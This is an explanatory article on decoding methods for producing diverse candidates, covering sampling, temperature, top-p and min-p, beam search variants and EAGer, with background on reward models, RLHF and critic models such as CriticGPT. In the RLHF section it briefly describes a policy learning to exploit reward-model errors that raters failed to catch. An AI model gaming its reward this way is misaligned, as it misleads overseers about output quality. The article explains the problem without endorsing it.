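# Generating diverse candidates with sampling and beam search for reward models and critic models

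## Language models, reward models and critics

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Several tokens are often reasonably likely, so the same model can answer the same prompt in many ways. The decoding method, which turns these probabilities into text, determines which answer is produced. Developers often generate several answers to a prompt, called candidates, and keep the best. Reward models help sort the candidates by scoring them, and critic models help by describing their errors.

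### From probabilities to text

Given some text, such as "The soup was", a language model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every position. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of "The capital of France is", where greedy decoding selects "Paris" because it has the highest probability, 0.92. This works well when a prompt has one correct answer. But the method is deterministic, so repeated runs on the same prompt produce the same answer, and generating several different candidates requires another decoding method.

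Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. Two runs can then part ways at any position, and everything after that point depends on a different beginning. The usual control is temperature, written T, which divides every logit before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i. Suppose only three tokens can follow "The soup was", and their logits are 2, 1 and 0.

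| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| cold | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| salty | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Temperature changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their order. At temperature 0.5, about seven runs in eight continue with "hot". At temperature 2, only half do, and nearly one in five continues with "salty". *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on a verifier for language models, states that sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature nears zero, and that every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely at very high temperatures.

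Most of the vocabulary makes no sense at any given position, so tokens should not be equally likely. Even sampling at temperature 1 can produce incoherent text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) traced this incoherence to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together receive too much probability. If the tail holds just 1% of the probability at each position, a 200-token passage has an 87% chance of containing at least one token from it, and the model generates every later token from a context that includes the mistake.

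Sampling can avoid very unlikely tokens by cutting off the tail of the distribution before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and samples from those. No single k suits every position. After "The capital of France is", k = 10 includes nine bad options, while at the start of a story, where hundreds of words might do, it excludes nearly all of them. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales and draws. The set is therefore larger when the model is more uncertain. In the soup example with p = 0.9, temperature 1 leaves "hot" and "cold" in the set (0.67 + 0.24 = 0.91), with rescaled probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. At temperature 2 the same two tokens reach only 0.81, so "salty" stays in as well. Practitioners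 almost always combine temperature with one of these cuts, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), because raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable.

### Beam search

Greedy decoding and sampling choose one token at each step and keep it, whereas beam search extends several partial answers at once. *A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) describes the standard version. With a beam width of K, the decoder holds K partial answers, each scored by the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. It extends each one with its K most probable next tokens, which makes K × K longer partial answers, and keeps the K with the highest scores. At the end, it can return the best answer or all K as candidates.

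Beam search can find a more probable sequence than greedy decoding. Suppose the first token is "The" with probability 0.6 or "A" with probability 0.4. The two most probable next tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 after "The", and 0.9 and 0.1 after "A". Greedy decoding picks "The" and then its most probable continuation, for a total probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Beam search with K = 2 keeps both first tokens and compares four pairs, with probabilities 0.30, 0.18, 0.36 and 0.04. The most probable pair starts with "A". Beam search can still miss the most probable full answer if it discards the beginning of that answer early.

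Every additional token adds a negative number to the score, so a raw sum favours short answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the common correction, which divides the sum by the answer's length raised to a power between 0.6 and 1. The score can also include a term that favours variety among the candidates.

The most probable text is often bad text. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the opening of a news story about unicorns and ran beam search with a width of 32. The output named a Mexican university and then repeated the name until the passage ended. At widths of 64 or more, the two larger versions of the model stopped immediately after the prompt. Holtzman and colleagues also found that each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of another, so a search for high-probability text gets stuck repeating it.

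GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and this failure is more a historical result than a current measurement, but the practice that grew out of it has lasted. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* reports that conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, still recommend it where the length of the output is fairly predictable, as in translation and summarisation. Both assessments concern beam search over the model's own probabilities. Beam search can extend, rank and prune partial outputs using any score that can be computed for them, and log probability is the traditional choice.

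### Scores from human comparisons

A reward model takes a prompt and a complete answer and outputs a single number, a score that tracks human judgement. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs this score.

The training data are comparisons, because people are steadier at comparing than at marking. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, note that human ratings are more consistent within one comparison than across separate ones. So a rater sees two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the better. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests, links these choices to scores. If the chosen answer has score s_c and the rejected answer has score s_r, then

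P(rater picks c over r) = σ(s_c − s_r), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

and the loss for that pair is −log σ(s_c − s_r). When the scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss 0.69. When the chosen answer leads by 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. When it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss, and a confident mistake costs far more than a confident success saves.

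The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the loss. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0. The loss also compares only answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't tie the scale for one prompt to the scale for another. The scores are meant for ranking candidates for the same prompt, and a 3 on one question and a 1 on another doesn't necessarily mean the first answer is better.

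Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, for about 33,000 prompts. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the preferences of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of new labellers with 69.6%. A reward model's score is therefore about as reliable as another labeller's judgement, at least on that data, and a method that selects high-scoring answers will also select some that were scored too highly.

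### Whole answers and single steps

The reward model just described gives one score to a finished answer. A process reward model instead scores a partial answer at the end of each step, such as each line of a worked maths solution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual training, in which annotators label each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model learns to predict the label from the problem and the steps so far.

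The difference between outcome and process reward models matters most when wrong reasoning leads to a right answer. A pupil who makes two sign errors that cancel out will still get the correct result, and a reward model trained only on final results does not learn to mark the work down. Language models also make such errors, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) gives this as the reason researchers developed process reward models. Step scores are also available before the answer is finished, so a search can use them to decide which partial answers to extend.

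Reward models that score each step cost more, since somebody has to label the steps. Their scores are also easy to misread. Lambert points out that a step label shows whether the step is sound, not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path. A valid line of algebra, for example, may not help solve the problem. Some researchers therefore label steps by sampling many continuations from each one and recording the share that reach the correct result. Pan and colleagues treat this share as a separate quantity, an estimate of future success rather than past correctness, and cite work in which a model that predicts both does better than one that predicts only future success.

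A single score for the whole solution has to combine the step scores, and the method of combining them can change which solution ranks higher. For example, a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 has a higher mean than one that scores 0.7 on every step (0.725 against 0.70). Taking the minimum, which treats a solution as no better than its worst step, ranks the second solution higher (0.7 against 0.2).

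### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reward models became standard equipment through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well on a reward model fitted to human judgements. The model in training is the policy. It usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people, and the loop then has four steps:

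1. The policy samples several answers to each prompt.
2. People rate or rank the answers.
3. Developers train a reward model on those judgements.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the answers it samples get higher scores.

For the last step, Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits the size of each update. They also subtracted a penalty, β log(π_new / π_old), from the reward. Here π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the policy in training and its starting version assign to the same answer, and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from its starting version. It is meant to limit overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps climbing after true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall. Developers can repeat the whole loop with fresh answers from the improved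 policy.

Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained with this method to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Training samples answers from the policy at two stages, first for people to compare and later for the reward model to score. The second stage is the weak point because, if the raters cannot tell that an answer is wrong, the reward model learns their mistake and the policy learns to exploit it.

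### Critics and judges

McAleese and colleagues, at OpenAI, built CriticGPT to address this weak point. A critic is a language model that takes a question and an answer and outputs a description of the errors in the answer (papers on mathematical proofs tend to call it a verifier). CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quotation from the answer, so a reader can see which lines the comment is about.

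One of their examples asks for a Python function that opens files only inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the requested path starts with the characters "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted that check and called it insecure, because a user could bypass it with a symbolic link or a similarly named directory. The comment is right, because a path in "/safedir_private" starts with the same characters and passes the check. CriticGPT also suggested a safer function for comparing the paths. A rater who skimmed the code might well have approved it.

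OpenAI also trained CriticGPT with the RLHF loop. The critic is the policy, its critiques are the candidates, and a reward model scores them. The researchers added Force Sampling Beam Search, which generates many critiques and selects among them with the same reward model.

A judge is a language model that outputs a score or a preference. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt in which the judge receives a user's question and two assistants' answers, gives a short explanation, and ends with a code for the first answer, the second or a tie. Researchers also call such a judge a generative reward model because it can stand in for a reward model. Its explanation may look just like a critique, but people use a judge for its verdict and a critic for its list of errors.

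The distinction matters in practice because a model can be good at one job and poor at the other. *RealCritic* (2025) criticizes an earlier benchmark, CriticBench, for counting a critique as high quality whenever its verdict on the solution was correct. A model could earn full marks by calling a wrong solution wrong without usefully explaining why. *RealCritic* instead measures whether a critique leads to a better solution.

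### Precision and recall

A critic can miss real errors or report errors that do not exist, and precision and recall measure these failures separately. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that the critic reports. Suppose a program contains 10 bugs, and a critic reports 6 of them along with 2 that do not exist. Its precision is 6/8 = 0.75, and its recall is 6/10 = 0.6.

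Precision and recall mean little on their own. A critic that flags every line of the program will miss very little but raise many false alarms. Some researchers combine the two into the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), which is 0.67 here. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses F1 to score critiques against ones written by people. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit whoever has to act on the critic's reports.

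Counting errors is also harder in practice than in the example, because nobody has a full list of the errors in a real answer. Researchers instead measure recall against a reference list, so a critic may get no credit for finding a real bug that isn't on the list. McAleese and colleagues had people insert known bugs into code, then asked raters whether each critique had caught them. They also asked separately about hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. Nitpicks are too trivial to help, but a strict measure of precision would count the accurate ones as correct.

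In OpenAI's experiments, longer critiques tended to cover more of the real problems but were also more likely to contain hallucinations and nitpicks. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced CriticGPT, describes the search procedure as a way to set this trade-off between precision and recall. The search is a decoding method and leaves the critic's weights unchanged.

A reward model can only select from the candidates it receives, and Li and colleagues found that the candidates from a beam often differ by little more than punctuation or a word ending. This raises the question of which decoding methods produce candidates different enough to be worth choosing between. For critic models, there is also the question of how much the decoding method affects what a critique includes, misses or makes up.

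## How sampling and beam search produce candidates that differ

Generating many candidates helps only if they differ in ways that matter. Suppose a model answers a hard maths question correctly 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of n independent candidates is right is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 81% for 16 candidates. If the 16 candidates are 4 independent answers, each repeated four times, the copies are right or wrong together, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

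Two solutions with different wording are effectively the same attempt if they make the same algebra mistake. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k candidates is correct. A perfect selector would get exactly this score, so pass@k is the highest accuracy a reward model can reach by choosing among the candidates a decoding method produces.

### Measuring diversity

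The most common measures of diversity count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models* (Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues, 2019) uses Dist-k, the number of different k-grams across all the candidates for a prompt, divided by the total number of tokens in those candidates. Dist-k is low when the candidates are identical sentences, and Dist-1 is 1 if no token repeats anywhere in the set.

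Counting distinct words can be a poor measure of how much sentences differ in meaning. "The soup was cold" and "The soup was not cold" contain 5 different words out of 9, for a Dist-1 of 0.56. "The soup was cold" and "Nobody had heated the broth" contain 8 out of 9, for a score of 0.89. The second pair scores much higher, although its sentences mean nearly the same thing and those in the first pair contradict each other.

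Dist-k also ignores how often each n-gram appears. If an eight-word text uses four different words, Dist-1 is 0.5 whether each word appears twice or one appears five times and the others once. Ippolito and colleagues therefore also reported Ent-k, the entropy of the n-gram frequencies, which is −Σ f log f, where f is each n-gram's share of the total. Ent-1 is 1.39 in the first case and 1.07 in the second.

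Embedding distance is meant to measure how much two candidates differ in meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives related texts similar vectors. The distance between two candidates is usually 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A paraphrase can be close to the original even if they share no words, but a sentence that says "cold" may also be close to one that says "not cold" because they share a topic. Semantic-guided diverse decoding uses embeddings to make candidates differ more while the model is generating them.

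It is often better to measure diversity directly, by counting the different final answers to a maths question or the different errors that a set of critiques identifies.

### What temperature and truncation can change

Consider again the three continuations of "The soup was", and suppose that the right one is "salty", the least likely of the three.

| Setting | Chance of "salty" in one sample | Chance that 16 samples include it |
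|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 1.6% | 23% |
| T = 1 | 9.0% | 78% |
| T = 2 | 18.6% | 96% |
| T = 1, top-p with p = 0.9 | 0% | 0% |

Temperature strongly affects whether an unusual answer appears. Truncation can only remove options. Here top-p sampling drops "salty", so even a thousand samples would not include it.

A high temperature adds randomness at every position in a worked solution. A few positions involve real choices, such as which method to try, but at many others only one token is right. Suppose there are 50 such positions and the right token has a probability of 0.99 at each. At temperature 1, the model gets all 50 right 61% of the time. At temperature 2, the probability of the right token falls to 0.91, and the chance of getting all 50 right falls below 1%. The solutions may then use more varied methods, but almost all of them will contain an error.

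Truncation is meant to remove wrong digits while keeping different solution methods possible. No fixed cutoff does this perfectly, because a rare but useful token and a rare mistake can have the same probability, and changing the temperature doesn't separate them.

### Min-p sampling and the dispute over it

In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed min-p sampling, a cutoff designed to work at high temperatures. It multiplies the probability of the most likely token by a base value, usually between 0.05 and 0.1, and drops every token whose probability is below the product. With a base value of 0.1 and "hot" at 0.67, the threshold is 0.067, so "salty", at 0.09, is kept.

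Min-p differs most from top-p when the model is confident. In one example from the min-p paper, the model has to complete a sentence saying that a rainbow results from the dispersion of something. It gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1, but only 34.4% at temperature 3. Top-p raises the latter to just 38.2% and keeps "water" and "a" among the options. Min-p raises it to 80.9%, gives "sunlight" the other 19.1%, and removes all other options.

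Min-p keeps every token whose logit is within T × ln(1 / p_base) of the highest, because the ratio of a token's probability to that of the top token is exp((zᵢ − z_max) / T). For a base value of 0.1, that margin is 2.3 at temperature 1 and 4.6 at temperature 2, so raising the temperature still lets in more tokens. Ding, Li and colleagues, in *Min-k Sampling*, list min-p alongside top-k and top-p as extremely sensitive to temperature.

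Nguyen and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. These are some of the accuracies they reported, in per cent:

| Method | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 29.6 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Top-p | 36.1 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Min-p | 35.2 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 6.2 |

At high temperatures, min-p's scores fall more slowly than top-p's, and the gap is very large at temperature 1.5. But the best score in the table is top-p's at temperature 0.7, where the difference between the two methods is within the margin of error. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, min-p scores between 24.6% and 29.2%. Random guessing would score 25%, so these results mostly show that the model could still produce a readable answer.

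The min-p paper, the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, claimed that people preferred min-p's writing. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and found that the original analysis had left out a third of the human scores, which were for plain temperature sampling. They then ran 12 tests comparing min-p with plain sampling and with top-p on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p did significantly better in five tests, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests.

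Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second human study that used different settings and a complete story instead of three short paragraphs. Schaeffer and colleagues interpreted its results the same way. Min-p beat other samplers mainly at temperatures where it scored below its own best, so someone who wants the best writing could lower the temperature instead.

Schaeffer and colleagues object to the benchmark results because the samplers were tuned unequally. In one of the original comparisons, min-p got about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as plain sampling, which gave it more chances to produce a high score by luck. Schaeffer and colleagues ran nine models of up to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, in base and instruction-tuned versions, at 31 temperatures and with six settings for each kind of truncation. When they compared each sampler's best score after the same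 number of tries, min-p matched the others or did slightly worse. After Nguyen and colleagues pointed out a problem with the prompt format, a rerun put min-p ahead on 2 of 12 models.

In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer (2025) says this began with a Stanford doctoral student who had spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came to think that all samplers were roughly the same and that he could make any of them look best by choosing which results to show.

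The critics seem to have the better case on the general claim, although they don't claim to have proved that all samplers are equal, and they accept that min-p may help somewhat at high temperatures. The GSM8K results on both sides score single answers, so they don't measure whether a method that is no better on average can still produce a set of 16 candidates with a higher pass@k. For now, min-p looks like a reasonable safeguard for someone who has already decided to sample at a high temperature, but not a strong reason to choose a high temperature.

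### Branching where the model is uncertain

A change in temperature applies equally to every position. EAGer, introduced in *EAGER* (Scalena, Zotos and colleagues, 2026), instead starts new candidates only at positions where the model's prediction is uncertain.

One method starts with a single answer and computes the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens at each step. The entropy ranges from near 0, when one token has nearly all the probability, to ln 20 (about 3.0), when all 20 are equally likely. If it exceeds a threshold, set between 1.8 and 2.7 depending on the model, the answer splits into two copies. One continues with the most likely token and the other with the second most likely. Otherwise, the model samples the next token as usual. Splitting stops once there are M candidates, and M was 32 in the main experiments.

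This saves computation in two ways. Candidates that split late share everything before the split, so the model generates that part only once. An easy question may also cause few splits or none, so it ends with a handful of candidates instead of 32. The basic version, EAGer-init, leaves the saved computation unused, while EAGer-adapt uses some of it to generate more candidates for questions that reached the limit of 32. The full version requires an answer key and generates the extra candidates for questions that don't have a correct candidate yet.

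Entropy is a plausible signal for this purpose. When the researchers sampled 32 answers per question from Qwen3 4B, answers with higher entropy peaks tended to come from questions that the model got right less often, with a correlation of about −0.55. But the model also gets many questions wrong while its entropy stays low, and EAGer would generate very few candidates for those.

On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 maths questions, the pass@k scores were as follows:

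| Model | 32 independent samples | EAGer-init | EAGer-adapt | Full EAGer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3B | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The headline gain of 37% matches the rise from 0.53 to 0.73 in the first row. That row is a poor test because SmolLM often got stuck repeating "The answer is:" in ordinary sampling, which made the baseline unusually weak. For the other models, a difference of 0.03 amounts to a single question.

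The token savings are more convincing. EAGer-adapt matched the pass@k of 32 independent samples on Qwen3 and DeepSeek with about half the tokens or fewer, and it needs no answer key. EAGer-init used even fewer tokens but found correct answers to fewer questions on three of the four models, so it skipped some useful candidates. Scalena and colleagues tested models of up to 20 billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers, leaving open whether the approach works for much larger models or open-ended writing.

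### Why plain beam search returns near-copies

Sampled candidates can differ from the first token. Beam search keeps only the K highest-scoring partial sequences at each step, so all of its candidates can end up with the same beginning.

Suppose beam search keeps K = 3 partial answers, and two of them have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05. The three most likely next tokens after the stronger one have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so the extended answers have probabilities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The weaker one can't exceed 0.05, even if its next token is certain. Beam search therefore drops it and keeps three continuations of the stronger one, which all share the same beginning.

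Beam search repeats this selection at the next step, among answers that already share most of their text. The differences that remain are the ones that lower probability the least, such as a synonym or a comma. Ippolito and colleagues show beam search captions for a photograph of a bus. One describes the bus as "stopped" at a bus stop, and the next describes it as "parked" there.

A wider beam adds less diversity than one might expect, because the extra places also go to the variations that lower the probability least. To produce different candidates, the search needs a rule that keeps some less probable ones.

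### Diverse beam search

Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, supplied such a reason by splitting the beam into groups and penalising each group for repeating the choices of earlier groups. With a beam of B places and G groups, each group has B / G places of its own. At every position in the text, the search does the following:

1. The first group takes an ordinary beam search step, with no penalty.
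2. The second group scores its possible next tokens by log probability, but subtracts λ from the score of any token that the first group has just chosen at this position. It then takes an ordinary step with the adjusted scores.
3. Each later group does the same, and subtracts λ once for every time an earlier group chose the token at this position.

Then all the groups move on to the next position. Each group has its own places for partial answers, so a high-scoring beginning in the first group can't push out any from the other groups.

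Take three groups with one place each, and three possible first tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their log probabilities are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. The first group chooses A. The second group gives A a score of −0.69 − λ, so it switches to B once λ exceeds ln(0.5 / 0.3), or about 0.51. The choices for different values of λ look like this:

| λ | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
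|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A | A | A |
| 0.4 | A | A | B |
| 0.6 | A | B | A |
| 1.0 | A | B | C |

When λ is 0.4, the second group repeats A, but the penalty for A then doubles and the third group picks B. When λ is 0.6, the second group picks B, so A and B each carry one penalty and the third group picks A, which still scores highest of the three. The three groups all make different choices only when λ exceeds ln(0.5 / 0.2), or about 0.92.

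Vijayakumar and colleagues found that diversity penalty strengths between 0.2 and 0.8 worked well for most of their tasks in diverse beam search, and that very high strengths produced ungrammatical text. They got the best results with as many groups as beams. They also tried penalties based on repeated n-grams and word embeddings, but the penalty based on a simple count of tokens did best.

The simple count compares tokens only at the same position, so a group can add one short word at the start and then repeat the rest of an earlier answer without penalty. It also treats two synonyms as completely different. Later on, the penalty can discourage a common word such as "the" in answers that have already diverged. In one of the alternatives that Vijayakumar and colleagues tested, the penalty fades as two answers accumulate differences.

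In a test on image captions with 20 candidates per image, the method more than doubled the measure of distinct 4-grams (four-word sequences), from 5.67 with plain beam search to 13.44. The best caption in each set improved by about 3%, from 27.3 to 28.1 on SPICE, which scores how well a caption matches human descriptions of the objects and relations in the image. Much of the new variety was in wording that didn't make any caption better.

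Variety was more useful for images with more to describe. Human judges preferred the new captions for about half of the simple images, which is no better than chance, and for 84% of the most complex ones, though that group had only 110 images.

The penalty also doesn't guarantee different candidates. Meister, Forster and Cotterell (2021), in *Determinantal Beam Search*, used diverse beam search with a penalty of 0.4 to produce five translations of a short German sentence. Four of the five were "But telling the truth is not a crime." This follows from the arithmetic above. If the model gives the best token a probability of 0.9 and the next one 0.05, λ has to exceed ln 18, or about 2.9, for the second group to choose the second token.

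### Stochastic beam search

A search can also rule out exact duplicates by sampling candidates without replacement. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) shows how to do this for whole texts with a small change to beam search.

The change relies on an old trick, which *Self-Improvement for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) summarises. Take the log probability of each option and add a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which a computer can generate as −ln(−ln U), with U drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The option with the highest total is an exact random sample from the original probabilities. Here is one draw for the tokens A, B and C:

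| Token | Log probability | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.5) | −0.69 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
| B (0.3) | −1.20 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| C (0.2) | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.24 |

B has the highest total in this draw, and over many draws it has the highest total 30% of the time. Taking the two highest totals gives B and A, which is a sample of two tokens without replacement. Two tokens sampled with replacement from the same three would be identical 38% of the time.

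There are far too many possible answers to add noise to each one, so the search scores partial answers instead. A partial answer's noisy score represents the highest noisy score among all its completions. This maximum also follows a Gumbel distribution, with its location set by the partial answer's log probability, so the search can draw it before scoring any extensions. It then draws scores for the possible extensions, under the condition that the highest equals the partial answer's score. At each step, it keeps the k partial answers with the highest noisy scores.

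Unlike ordinary beam search, this search never discards a partial answer that could be completed into one of the top k answers. Each partial answer has the score of its best completion, so if it falls outside the top k, all its completions do too. The search therefore returns the same k answers it would have found by adding noise to the score of every possible answer and keeping the k highest.

Exact sampling without replacement helps researchers estimate an average over a model's outputs without wasting samples on repeats. It is less helpful for getting different ideas, because two texts that differ by one comma count as separate draws, and exact duplicates are already rare when long answers are sampled in the ordinary way. Meister and colleagues likewise note that sampling without replacement does not guarantee diversity.

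### Determinantal beam search

Plain beam search scores each candidate on its own. Meister and colleagues changed it to score whole sets and penalize those that contain similar candidates.

At each step, the search builds a matrix with one row and one column for each candidate, meaning each possible extension of the current partial answers. Each diagonal entry measures how good a candidate is, and each off-diagonal entry measures how similar two candidates are. The search then looks for the set of k candidates whose rows and columns form the submatrix with the largest determinant. For two candidates, the determinant is the product of their diagonal entries minus the square of their similarity entry.

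Suppose candidates A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.35, and the search must keep two. A and B are near-copies with a similarity of 0.9, while C has a similarity of 0.1 to both. A weight w controls how much similarity counts. In the matrix for these candidates, each diagonal entry is the candidate's probability plus w, because every candidate has a similarity of 1 to itself, and every other entry is w times the similarity between the two candidates.

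| Pair | Determinant, w = 0 | Determinant, w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| A and C | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| B and C | 0.14 | 0.45 |

With w = 0, the search keeps A and B, as plain beam search would. With w = 0.3, the overlap between A and B lowers their combined score enough that the search keeps A and C instead. No group has to go first, and the result can't contain exact duplicates because the search picks from a single pool of different texts. In the example about truth and crime, the search returned five different translations, but all five made the same point.

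This limit comes from the similarity measure, which counts the word sequences two texts share, allowing for gaps. Another measure could replace it if the search can compute it quickly for thousands of pairs at every step. Finding the best set of candidates is too slow except in tiny cases, so the search builds the set greedily, one candidate at a time.

Meister and colleagues compared the methods by the share of unique n-grams in sets of 20 translations of similar quality. From German to English, the share was 0.19 with determinantal beam search and 0.16 with plain, diverse and stochastic beam search. From English to French, it was 0.18 with both determinantal and stochastic beam search. The gains from determinantal beam search are small, and the researchers had tuned two settings of their similarity measure on separate data.

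### Comparing the methods, and filtering a larger set

Researchers who introduce a method usually also choose its tests. Ippolito and colleagues compared a range of existing methods on the same two tasks, replying to lines of film dialogue and captioning images. Each method produced 10 candidates. For the dialogue task, people judged whether each reply to 100 prompts was fluent, adequate and interesting, making 3,000 judgements per method.

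They also tried generating 100 candidates and keeping 10. One filter kept the 10 most probable. The other used embeddings to group the candidates by meaning, then kept the most probable ones from each group. The table gives the share of replies that passed each test, along with Dist-2.

| Method | Fluent | Adequate | Interesting | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 samples, T = 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.87 |
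| 10 samples, T = 1, top-k with k = 10 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Beam search with a penalty for repeated tokens | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 100 samples with top-k, most probable 10 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 100 samples with top-k, 10 from groups | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Beam search, width 100, 10 from groups | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

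Sampling produced more varied replies than beam search, but their quality was lower. The beam search replies were fluent partly because they were so bland. Replies to "Look, nobody knows we did it" included "I don't know what to say" and "I don't know what's going on" from beam search, and "They're our ships" from sampling at temperature 1.

Oddly, the penalty for repeated tokens produced a lower Dist-2 than plain beam search. Ippolito and colleagues attribute this penalty to Vijayakumar and colleagues but describe a version without groups. It compares each candidate with the partial answers from the previous step, and all the candidates still compete for the same places in the beam. The result is therefore weak evidence against the original diverse beam search.

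Generating extra candidates and filtering them worked well for dialogue. Choosing the most probable 10 of 100 samples, rather than taking 10 directly, raised the share of fluent replies from 0.75 to 0.92, and the replies were still much more varied than those from a plain beam. A beam of 100 with grouping did even better on fluency but took a lot of computation, so Ippolito and colleagues recommended sampling the large set. The gains were much smaller for captions. On SPICE, the best of 10 sampled captions improved from 0.272 to 0.282, and the best from a beam from 0.283 to 0.288.

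Grouping candidates and discarding any group with only one or two members suits conversation better than problem-solving. In conversation, the strange replies this removes are usually bad. On a hard maths question, the one candidate in a hundred that reaches an unusual answer may be the correct one. Filtering by probability has the same weakness, and a score that tracks correctness would be a better filter than either.

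In the same study, the usual diversity measures didn't rise with human ratings of how interesting the replies were. Higher Dist-2 went along with lower fluency and adequacy, so a method that improves only the diversity score may have made the candidates worse.

### How much carries over to newer models

The numbers for beam methods come from small translation, captioning and dialogue models of 2016 to 2021, so they are a poor guide to the gains from a current model. The arithmetic still applies, and it suggests a problem for long answers. Scalena and colleagues point out that most tokens in a model's step-by-step reasoning are predictable and only a few are real decisions. Where the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, a penalty has to exceed 4.6 to change the choice, and the change would probably introduce an error. A penalty between 0.2 and 0.8 does nothing at those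 positions. It can change the choice at the real decisions, but it may only swap one way of starting a sentence for another.

Scalena and colleagues treat independent sampling as the standard method for reasoning models and compare their own method with it. This fits Ippolito and colleagues' 2019 advice to sample a large set and then choose from it. Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that temperature and careful tuning matter more than the exact truncation rule, at least for models of up to 9 billion parameters on school maths.

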